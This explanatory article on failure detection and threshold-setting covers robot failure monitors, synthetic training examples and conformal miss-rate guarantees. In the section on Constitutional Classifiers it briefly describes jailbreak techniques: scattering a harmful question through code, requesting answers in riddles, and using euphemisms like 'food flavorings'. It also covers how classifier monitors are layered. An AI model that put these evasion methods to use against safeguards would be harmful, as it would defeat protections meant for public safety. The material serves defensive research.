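Deep one-class methods try to solve this by learning which features to compare. *Deep SVDD* trains a neural network to convert safe examples into features that fit inside a small sphere. An *autoencoder* learns to compress and rebuild safe inputs, and its error in rebuilding an input is the score. Ruff and colleagues caution that the right training objective is less clear here than in ordinary deep learning, because the training is mostly unsupervised.

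Missed labels shift the boundary of a one-class method only slightly, at least in simple cases. If labellers overlook 30 of 100 failures among 10,000 cases, those 30 end up among the safe examples. In the two-bell-curve example, a level set that excludes 5% of the supposedly safe cases then extends up to 0.97 instead of 0.96, and the shift is no larger if the 30 are the mildest failures. But if many overlooked failures look alike, they can form a dense cluster, which a flexible method will include in the safe region.

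### New successes and familiar-looking failures

A method that has learned a region for cats can leave a new breed of cat outside it. It can also let a dog in, because, as Ruff and colleagues point out, a dog with fur like a particular cat's can match that cat more closely, pixel by pixel, than other cats do. New lighting or a new camera can shift all the safe cases at once. A reading can also be ordinary in itself but abnormal for its location, such as a freezing temperature in the Amazon rainforest.

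Robots that learn by imitation provide a good test because their training data consist of successful demonstrations. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, which monitors such a robot and raises an alarm when a run seems to be failing. Neither of its two stages uses failed runs.

The first stage produces a score at each moment. Xu and colleagues compared several, and two did best in simulation:

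- **logpZO** trains a network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to come out as improbably large noise, so the squared size of the noise is the score.
- **Random network distillation** trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The first network practises only on successful runs, so the mismatch between the two tends to grow when the input is unfamiliar.

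The second stage sets a threshold that varies during the task. Xu and colleagues averaged the score at each moment over one set of successful runs, then measured how far the scores in another set rose above that average. They placed the threshold so that about 95% of successful runs should stay below it from start to finish. This method, a form of conformal calibration, bounds only the rate of false alarms.

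The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best balanced accuracy in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An engineer would have to choose a score before seeing these results, so could easily do worse. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean missing 43% of failures.

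Thresholds set in familiar conditions did not always work in new ones. In simulation, they still worked well when Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues either crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. The robot succeeded in 58% of 50 runs with the crumpled towel, but with the familiar-condition thresholds, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

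Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. Counting them that way would be reasonable if jerky movement were dangerous, but it redefines failure after the test. They also tried setting the threshold from successes in the new conditions, to allow for the change, but someone has to collect those successes before a suitable threshold exists.

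### Choosing what counts as unusual

The choice of score can matter more than the threshold, because the score determines which kinds of difference from the safe examples count as unsafe. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compared detectors on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. Each detector's threshold was the 95th percentile of its scores in 50 successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robots' camera images with those from earlier successes flagged all of these successful runs, although they had flagged at most 5% of successes with familiar boxes.

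Agia's own detector, STAC, measures how much a robot's planned actions change from one moment to the next. With the unfamiliar boxes, it flagged only 7% of successes and caught 99% of failures. It caught only 44% of failures in which the robot's plans stayed consistent, such as when it steadily put an object in the wrong place. Image-based detectors might do better on these. Agia then added a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the robot was making progress. Together they caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms.

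A similar model can also screen out anomalies that aren't failures, such as a fly landing on the table or somebody walking past in the background. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a system built to do this. FIDeL compares small patches of the camera image with the matching moment in successful demonstrations. When enough patches look unusual, it raises an alarm and gives a vision-language model a description of the task, a reference image, the current image and a map of the suspicious areas. The model then decides whether to keep the alarm.

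When harmless anomalies in a soldering task were counted as safe, the share of safe moments that FIDeL's anomaly detector classified correctly fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, the system had a miss rate of 14.2% and a false-alarm rate of 25.2%. These rates are for individual moments, not whole runs, but they still imply many interruptions. The filter also discarded a few genuine failures, and because it acts only on alarms, it can't recover failures that the anomaly detector missed. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to press buttons in a certain order, where each image may look normal even when the order is wrong.

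The underlying scores were also far from perfect. Given one anomalous and one ordinary moment, FIDeL's detector scored the anomalous one higher 87% of the time in soldering, but only 70.5% on average across a set of ten household and industrial tasks. On that set, logpZO reached 65% and an autoencoder did no better than chance. Rolland and colleagues note that autoencoders often learn to rebuild unusual inputs too.

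### A surgical robot and two cameras

Where the boundary falls depends on what the model can see, as a surgical-robot failure detector shows. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations of four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back synthetic tissue. The model learns what the camera should show four frames later, given recent images and the robot's commanded movements. The detector then scores how implausible the actual image is.

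For each task, Huang and colleagues ran the robot until they had 19 successes and used the highest score from those runs as the threshold. Their method needs at least 19 successes to support a 5% bound on false alarms. Xu and colleagues had used as few as 12 successes to set the width of some bands on the real robot. Huang and colleagues then tested their detector on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, separately for a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera.

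| Result | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in successful runs | 2.5% | 0% |
| Failures caught | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Natural failures caught (90 runs) | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Deliberately induced failures caught (230 runs) | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| Insecure grasps of a needle caught (20 runs) | 18 | 0 |
| Insecure grasps of a ring caught (20 runs) | 20 | 0 |
| Failures caught if the threshold allows 5% false alarms | 96.9% | 48.8% |

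The last row uses thresholds that Huang and colleagues chose using the test results. Even with these thresholds, the fixed camera's figure rises by less than three percentage points, so its threshold was not the main problem. An insecure grasp probably looks much like a secure one from a distance, so no reasonable threshold can separate them.

Engineers can easily stage failures such as a dropped needle or a blocked camera, but these may be more obvious than the mistakes a robot makes by itself. A detector's miss rate on staged failures can therefore be lower than its miss rate on natural ones.

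The bound on false alarms also holds only if future successes resemble the 19 used for calibration. All the demonstrations came from one operator, and real patients would vary far more than synthetic tissue. Huang and colleagues say moving to real tissue would require larger and more varied data sets, as well as new successful runs to set the thresholds.

### When a few known failures help

Most engineers will have a few recorded failures, and ignoring them seems wasteful. Support vector data description can use unsafe examples to tighten its boundary. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested how learning from one kind of failure affects a model's detection of other kinds. They compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, a version that also learns from labelled failures, and set both thresholds for the same target false-alarm rate.

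The outcome depended on how closely the known failures resembled safe cases. In data on radio frequency misuse, Ye and colleagues added one type of misuse that looked much like normal signals. Detection of that type and a related one rose from almost zero to more than 93%, but detection of two other types fell by over 50%. Adding a type that looked very different from normal signals instead hardly changed detection rates.

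Pictures of clothing gave similar results. Tops were the safe class, and every other garment counted as a failure. Adding shirts, which look like tops, to the training data made the model better at detecting pullovers but worse at detecting some garments that look unlike shirts. Adding sneakers raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to at least 80% and changed detection of the other garments little. Adding both shirts and sneakers improved detection of most garments, but the model became worse at detecting trousers in all three mixtures of the two that Ye and colleagues tried.

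The gripper example suggests why this happens. With no known failures, the detector flags extreme values at both ends. If the engineer adds crushed objects and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, the best detector for crushing flags everything above +1.64 and nothing at the lower end. It now catches milder crushing but misses every drop. Crushed objects at +6 would give no reason to move the boundary, because the original one already catches them.

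An ordinary classifier can depend even more on the failures it has seen. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a test with coloured digits in which a classifier trained on only some of the possible anomalies scored an anomaly above a normal image 75% of the time, compared with 98% for one trained on a separate set of stand-in anomalies.

Adding known failures to the training data is therefore a good idea if they cover the kinds that are likely to occur, or if they lie far from safe operation. It is risky if they closely resemble safe operation and other kinds of failure could also occur. An engineer with several kinds of recorded failure can test for this risk by leaving out one kind at a time during training and measuring how often the detector misses it.

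Another option is to keep the one-class detector unchanged and run a second detector beside it, raising an alarm if either flags the case. The pair still catches every failure the first detector caught, but it can add false alarms. Huang and colleagues tried this by adding a second one-class score, logpZO, to their own. With the fixed camera, the share of failures caught rose from 46.2% to 64.1%, still with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

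## Do synthetic unsafe examples put the boundary in the right place?

When real failures are scarce, engineers can generate some. They can blend known failures, place artificial points around the safe cases, or have a language model write dangerous requests from a list of rules. All three methods replace missing evidence with an assumption about what failures look like, and the boundary follows that assumption. The resulting boundary can block most attacks in tests, but it can't cover a kind of failure that neither the data nor the rules contain. Generated harmless examples also help a classifier catch more unsafe cases without raising more false alarms.

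Generated examples are usually called *synthetic negatives*, but the term is ambiguous. In robotics papers that call unsafe cases negatives, it means made-up failures. In content moderation, it usually means made-up harmless texts, often ones that resemble harmful texts. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) uses "hard negatives" for both unsafe and safe examples. Its 6,400 hard negatives include 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe and 2,500 safe documents that look dangerous. These push the boundary in opposite directions, so it helps to call the unsafe ones *synthetic unsafe examples* and the safe ones *harmless look-alikes*.

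### Blending and rewriting known failures

The best-known blending method is SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002. It takes an unsafe example a, picks another unsafe example b from among its nearest neighbours (usually the nearest five), and draws a random number λ between 0 and 1. The new example is

a + λ(b − a)

Suppose a robot's gripper has crushed two objects, at grip forces 2 and 3 standard deviations above normal. With λ = 0.4, SMOTE adds a synthetic crushed object at 2.4. Unlike copying, this fills the gap between the two examples. But no value of λ gives a crushed object at 1.8, even if that force would crush some objects. The boundary has to go between the safe cases and the mildest recorded failure, and interpolation provides no evidence about that range.

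Interpolation can also put examples labelled unsafe among safe ones. In the earlier gripper example, with nine crushed objects at +2 and one dropped object at −2, the drop's five nearest neighbours are all crushed objects. New examples made from the drop are spread evenly between −2 and +2, where about 95% of safe grips lie, but they are all labelled unsafe. If SMOTE makes nine new examples from each failure, the average force of the unsafe examples rises from 1.6 to about 1.78. When safe examples are plentiful, logistic regression depends on the unsafe examples only through their average, so a drop's score falls even further below that of a normal grip.

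A language model can write a new text that stays close to an old one, which helps because sentences can't be averaged in this way. Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) did this in *GRAID* with harmful requests to chatbots, starting from 600 examples of each of four kinds of harm. In the first stage, they represented each request as a point by adding up the lists of numbers that stand for its words. They then trained a language model to write requests of the same kind, with a penalty for straying from that point. The penalty keeps the new examples spread out in much the same way as the old ones.

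In the second stage, another language model rewrites the requests, for example by changing their tone or length. Each rewrite must score below 0.85 for similarity to the original (1 means identical), still fit the original harm label, and contain at least one of the requested changes. The model gets up to five rounds to fix a rewrite that fails.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of two data sets. Using both stages raised the average F-score from 0.57–0.68 to 0.68–0.77. Skipping the checks on the second stage's output lowered the score in all four cases, in one of them to below the score with the first stage alone. The classifiers only sorted harmful requests into four types, with no safe class, so the gains don't show where a boundary between safe and unsafe requests would fall.

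### Surrounding the safe region

Other methods don't need any known failures. *Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, trains the model to treat unrelated real data as abnormal. A detector of faulty machine parts, for example, could be trained with photographs of animals as the abnormal examples. *Virtual outlier synthesis*, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2022, generates the outliers instead. It fits a bell curve to the features of each known class, draws points from the curve and keeps only the least likely ones. The network then learns to separate these from real examples.

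How far from the safe centre the artificial points begin determines how permissive the boundary is. In the two-bell-curve example, if artificial points lie on both sides of the safe centre and outnumber safe cases beyond a chosen distance, a flexible classifier puts its boundary at that distance.

| Distance at which artificial points begin | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 48% |
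| 2.58 | 1% | 72% |
| 3.00 | 0.3% | 84% |

The boundaries in the first two rows match the one-class boundaries that have the same false-alarm rates. By choosing a distance, the engineer has also chosen a threshold. Like the one-class boundaries, these flag deviations in either direction.

Artificial unsafe examples that are too far from the safe ones have little influence on the boundary. If the most extreme safe example is at a distance of 3 and the nearest artificial one is at 6, the boundary with the widest margin lies at 4.5 and misses more than 99% of unsafe cases. Using images from an unrelated dataset as unsafe examples carries the same risk, because a photograph of an animal is much easier to tell from one of a normal machine part than a photograph of a part with a hairline crack is.

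### Writing examples from rules

If engineers describe a kind of harm that is missing from their data, a language model can generate thousands of examples of it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method to protect Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly all questions in a field and could lead a novice through the many steps of making a weapon.

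Sharma and colleagues started with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for the categories. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They added ordinary harmless text and trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the chatbot's replies as it writes them.

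The table compares two systems from 2025 with a newer one described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). "All four" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Weapons covered | Refusals on real traffic | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four | About 44% | No report answered all ten test questions, in over 3,000 hours |
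| Improved 2025 version | Chemical | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks |
| 2026 version | All four | 0.05% | No attack answered all eight test questions in full detail, in 1,700 hours |

The prototype's boundary was extremely conservative. Hardly any of Claude's users ask about such weapons, so nearly all of those refusals must have been false alarms. The later figures are less directly comparable because the improved 2025 version covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all four types of weapon, the same method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

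The low refusal rate of the improved 2025 version came partly from synthetic data and partly from new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless side of the constitution, added training data, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer real conversations. The classifier learned what to look for from the synthetic examples, but the position of the boundary was set by a limit on false alarms.

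Even so, attackers found weaknesses that a new threshold couldn't fix. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long stretch of computer code, and others that make the chatbot answer in riddles or call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Neither the message nor the reply looks harmful by itself. They responded with a classifier that reads the two together, which even a classifier trained on messages alone could do without special training. In their tests, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. These counts are so small that the lower rate could be due to chance, but the change addresses a real weakness. As with the surgical robot's two cameras, the classifier could detect some unsafe cases only when it received different information.

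The 2026 version adds a first check that takes little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate second check. It uses a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that works on the chatbot's internal features. The first check can raise many false alarms because flagging a conversation only sends it to the second check. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of traffic reached the second check. Paid attackers in the test programme found no universal jailbreak for that version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

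### How harmless examples reduce misses

When false alarms are limited, harmless training examples also help a classifier catch unsafe cases. Suppose a classifier trained only on weapons requests and ordinary chat gives high scores to anything about chemistry. If 2% of traffic is chemistry homework and false alarms are limited to 0.5% of traffic, the threshold must be high enough to let at least three quarters of the homework through. Disguised weapons requests that score no higher than that homework also get through. If the training data include harmless chemistry, the classifier has to rely on something other than the topic. Homework scores then fall, so the threshold can be lowered without exceeding the limit.

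Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the synthetic harmless examples while keeping a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. This is good evidence that ordinary text isn't enough, but the synthetic examples covered many topics, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from those that resemble unsafe text. A second test removed one of three groups at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which the classifiers were supposed to allow. Removing any group made performance worse, and no group was the most important for both classifiers. Examples close to the forbidden topic therefore help, but so do examples farther away.

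Synthetic safe examples can also resemble unsafe ones too closely. Sharma and colleagues left out one set of automatically generated "benign" examples because their similarity to the forbidden categories made the training data noisier. Such examples have the same effect as borderline failures that human labellers have missed.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a much larger attempt to use look-alikes. HaloGuard is a family of openly available classifiers from the company Astroware AI that check requests before a chatbot answers them. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and the training, evaluation and test data together contain 1,259,451 records:

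- **Harmful requests:** 35%.
- **Harmless requests close to the edge of a rule:** 48%.
- **Ordinary harmless requests:** 17%.

Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a request about how to commit arson and a fire investigator's question might both mention accelerants and ignition points. These look-alikes are meant to stop the classifier from blocking questions like the investigator's. A second harmless group, ordinary requests, should keep it from blocking everyday text just because of an aggressive tone or odd formatting.

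This mix also implicitly sets how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. About 42% of the records near the edges of the rules are harmful. If only 1% of similar requests in real use were harmful, a threshold of 0.5 would treat a miss as about 72 times as bad as a false alarm, by the same calculation as for undersampling. HaloGuard's developers set thresholds on held-out data instead, but this changes the relative weight only if those data have a more realistic mix.

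When they added translations without controlling the proportions, harmless translations grew to about 66% of the data, and the classifier caught fewer harmful requests in English. Making unsafe examples rarer thus made the boundary more permissive, even though every example was synthetic.

An early version of HaloGuard had the opposite problem in other languages. The developers had translated only the harmful requests, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated harmful requests together with their harmless counterparts. This accident is closer to a clean test of matched harmless examples than HaloGuard's comparisons with rival classifiers, which differ in size and design as well as in training data.

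The repair was incomplete. In a multilingual evaluation, the smaller HaloGuard model still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to a small share of harmful examples in those languages, but poor translations or the underlying model's weaker ability in them seem more likely explanations. The harmful share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the false-alarm rate was only 22.5%, and a shortage of harmful examples would normally cause misses rather than false alarms.

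### Whose idea of harm the boundary follows

A classifier trained on examples generated from written rules learns those rules, even if they describe the harm incorrectly. Developers can therefore move the boundary easily by rewriting the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company released Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately very broad biology classifier. It then rewrote the constitution, which contains the classifier's rules, to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure doesn't show how many more harmful requests the new classifier misses.

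The starting model can also affect what a classifier treats as harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked best when built from a model with no safety training. They suggest that a safety-trained model may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

Judging a classifier by the rules that generated its training data can make it look better than it is. On seven public sets of test requests, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful requests on average and raised false alarms on 4.3% of harmless ones. Its developers reviewed 1,420 errors from their English tests against their own constitution and decided that the test labels were wrong in 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. With these corrections, the miss rate fell to 3.1%.

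Some of the corrections are easy to accept. One test set counts "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, and another disputed request asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". But the review settled these disputes using the same constitution that had shaped the training data, so its decisions were likely to match the classifier's. If the constitution leaves out a real harm, the classifier will probably miss it, and the review will then count the miss as a labelling error. The lower figure therefore measures how well the classifier follows the constitution. A team that trusts the public labels should still plan for a miss rate of 9.5%.

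### Tests on real cases

Testing on real text can reveal problems that generated test cases miss. The improved 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally had fewer such false alarms. This suggests that the smaller ones had learned too little to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry, which more examples might not fix.

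Dobrovolskyi's results seem more reassuring, but the test on real documents was limited. More than half of the training set was synthetic, yet the system correctly classified 93.8% of 500 documents from public collections, compared with 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents. Most of the 500 came from the same kinds of sources as the real part of the training data, including the same archive of company emails and the same database of software flaws. They also covered only four of the seven categories, because no suitable public data exist for leaked passwords, financial records or classified files. Synthetic examples are most needed for these three categories, where nobody could check them against real documents.

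Real misuse is harder still to test for, because nobody knows how much of it has gone unnoticed. One approach is to add a detector that works differently. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it replies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This shows that real misuse can escape a company that already uses several kinds of detector, though it doesn't give a miss rate for any classifier trained on synthetic data. A test set written from the same rules as the training data would probably not reveal such a gap, because it would leave out the same kinds of misuse.

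## How many real failures does a guaranteed miss rate require?

A low miss rate on test data is only an estimate. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, a team needs at least 99 real failures that it hasn't used for training. For 0.1%, it needs at least 999. If failures are rare, finding that many can mean labelling a million cases or more. Safe cases are much easier to collect, but a threshold based on them limits only false alarms.

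### Setting a threshold from known failures

*Conformal calibration* is a way of setting a threshold so that one chosen error rate stays below a stated level. To keep the miss rate below δ, an engineer takes a trained model, uses it to score n failures that played no part in its training, and then follows three steps:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = δ(n + 1), rounded down.
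3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every case that scores at least that much.

Suppose δ is 2% and there are 199 failures. Then k is 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. A new failure is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking, from below all the old scores to above them all. Four of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 4 in 200, or 2%.

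This reasoning works for any distribution of scores and any model, though a poor model has to flag more safe cases to reach the same miss rate. It requires only that the new failure is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 failures is equally likely.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applied the rule to filters that allow or block a simulated ball's planned movements in a maze. With 598 failures and a target miss rate of 2%, the threshold was the 11th-lowest score. Three filters that represented the camera images differently missed 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.1% of new failures, all within sampling error of the target, but they refused very different shares of safe movements.

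A fixed threshold can't replace calibration because it can produce different miss rates in different detectors. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) compared two publicly available detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Calibrating for a 5% miss rate put their typical thresholds at 0.277 and 0.420, and both then missed just under 5% on average.

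Lowering the target miss rate from 5% to 1% raised the false-alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9% across both detectors and three ways of scoring an image. The detectors gave some images of tiny or distant fires a score of zero, and no threshold above zero can catch those.

### The smallest sample that works

The rule needs k to be at least 1, because otherwise there is no score to use as the threshold. That requires δ(n + 1) ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/δ − 1. A 2% target needs at least 49 failures, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999.

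With very few known failures, a warning system can guarantee a low miss rate only by flagging almost everything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove that if the system only compares a new case's rank with those of n known failures, its false-alarm rate can't be guaranteed to fall below 1 − (n + 1)δ, where δ is the target miss rate. With nine failures and a 1% target, that limit is 90%.

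At the minimum sample size, the threshold is the lowest score among the failures, so one unusual failure can determine where the boundary falls. Luo and colleagues found that a somewhat larger sample was enough for good results in practice. For a 5% target miss rate, the minimum is 19 failures, and about 30 worked well.

### The rule of three

The conformal guarantee applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of failures that the engineer might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can miss more failures than the target allows. With 99 failures and a 1% target, there is a 37% chance that the threshold misses more than 1% of future failures, and a 5% chance that it misses more than 3%.

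The same arithmetic applies to a system that has caught every failure in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n failures is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. By this *rule of three*, the miss rate after n failures without a miss could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A system that caught all of 100 failures could still have a miss rate of about 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or have had one themselves.

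An engineer who wants 95% confidence in a particular threshold needs enough failures to make (1 − δ)ⁿ at most 5%. The table compares the two kinds of guarantee. Its last two columns give the average number of randomly chosen cases that people would have to label to find that many failures when one case in 10,000 is unsafe.

| Highest miss rate | Failures needed, on average | Failures needed, 95% confidence | Cases to label, on average | Cases to label, 95% confidence |
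|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 190,000 | 590,000 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 490,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 990,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 10 million | 30 million |

These failures are only for setting the threshold, so the team needs more for training. The number of labels needed is also inversely proportional to the prevalence of failures. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that this holds whenever someone measures a miss rate from random samples. If the miss rate is about 10%, measuring it with a standard error of three percentage points takes 100 failures, and finding them takes another million labels at this prevalence.

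### Capping one error and minimising the other

*Neyman–Pearson classification* caps one error rate and minimizes the other. For safety, the natural choice is to cap the miss rate. In the two-bell-curve example, a 5% cap puts the boundary at about −0.64, with a false-alarm rate of 36%. The calculation doesn't use prevalence, so the boundary stays there however rare unsafe cases become.

A cap on the miss rate, like balancing the classes, implies a judgement about how bad a miss is. At 1% prevalence, a boundary at −0.64 minimises expected loss only if a miss is about 360 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, a miss must be about 3,600 times as bad. A team that keeps the same cap as failures become rarer therefore accepts more false alarms for each failure it catches.

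Setting the threshold so that the sample just meets the cap doesn't reliably keep the true error rate under it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation with 1,000 data sets in which thresholds chosen this way exceeded a 5% cap about half the time. The paper's own method ranks held-out scores from the class whose error is being capped, then picks the rank that keeps the chance of exceeding the cap below a chosen level. With 598 failures and a 2% cap, 95% confidence requires setting the threshold at the 7th-lowest score instead of the 11th.

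Tong and colleagues also tried to predict which countries were about to have a state-led mass killing. Only 60 of their 6,365 records preceded one. Their method holds out half of those 60, and 30 records are too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, even at 90% confidence. They suggested capping the miss rate at 20% for political scientists who could tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

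If the classes overlap, it may be impossible to keep both error rates below a low cap. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, avoid this by letting the classifier leave difficult cases undecided. In the two-bell-curve example, both error rates among the decided cases could be 5% if the system left about 43% of cases to a person. The method still needs real failures, because it calibrates on both classes, and it doesn't limit how many of the undecided failures the person misses.

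### Which error rate can a team afford to guarantee?

Conformal calibration works just as well with safe cases, but then it limits the false-alarm rate instead of the miss rate. When 1 in 10,000 cases is unsafe, a 1% limit on false alarms requires labeling about 99 random cases, while a 1% limit on misses requires labeling about 990,000. This makes the false-alarm guarantee tempting when failures are rare. FAIL-Detect gives this guarantee for robots. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) similarly calibrates on safe examples to limit how often a system interferes unnecessarily with a language model's output. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead calibrates on unsafe examples, so pilots can choose a miss rate.

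A detector with a guaranteed limit on false alarms can still have almost any miss rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for three language models that detect phishing and spam, with a 1% limit on false alarms. All three models stayed within the limit, but they missed 0.5%, 12.5% and 43.6% of the unwanted emails.

The worst of the three, GPT-4o, gave only ten different scores, so many emails tied. To stay within the limit, the threshold had to be set where a whole block of them passed. When Bista and colleagues averaged three varied answers for each email, the number of different scores rose to 105 and the miss rate was 27%. The false-alarm guarantee was equally valid before and after the averaging, so it does not show when a detector is missing nearly half of what it should catch.

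### Failures that the guarantee doesn't cover

A guaranteed miss rate is an average over all kinds of failure. When Sandireddy's detectors met their 5% target, they missed less than 1% of images with both fire and smoke but more than 8% of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. One of the maze filters had a larger gap. It missed 1.8% of all failures but 15% of those caused by a movable block, because its representation of the images had lost the block.

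Setting a separate threshold for each kind of failure solves this, if the system can tell which kind it might be facing, but each threshold needs its own sample. If smoke without fire made up 5% of failures, guaranteeing a 1% miss rate for it would take 99 such cases, or about 1,980 failures in total. If 1 in 10,000 examples were a failure, finding that many would take nearly 20 million labels.

The guarantee also requires future failures to resemble the old ones. It still holds if only the prevalence of failures changes, but not if a new kind of failure appears. If the model always scores 5% of future failures low because they are of a new kind, a guaranteed miss rate of 1% becomes about 6%. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random movements, and their guarantee doesn't yet cover movements that a planner chooses.

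Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to each failure separately, so one miss may still make another more likely. This matters little to a driver who will probably face only one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many misses at once.

Label errors can also break the guarantee. It still holds if labellers miss failures at random, but if they overlook the mildest 30% of failures, as in the earlier example, the guarantee covers only the other 70%, and a stated miss rate of 1% is really about 31%.

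Safe cases that labellers wrongly call unsafe have the opposite effect. They tend to have low scores, so they pull the threshold down and cause false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives a correction for this excess caution. Sometimes the label is a matter of judgement. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), people watch a robot and stop it when it seems unsafe, so a nervous observer produces a more conservative boundary.

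### Looking for failures where they are likely

Engineers can label fewer cases by searching where failures are most likely, for example among the cases that the model scores highest. Suppose a million cases contain 100 failures, and 80 of them are among the 10,000 highest-scoring cases. Engineers can then find those 80 by labelling only 1% of the cases.

Calibrating on these 80 failures would put the threshold above the search cut-off, because all 80 score above it. The 20 failures below the cut-off would then be missed, so the true miss rate would be at least 20%, even if the target was 2%.

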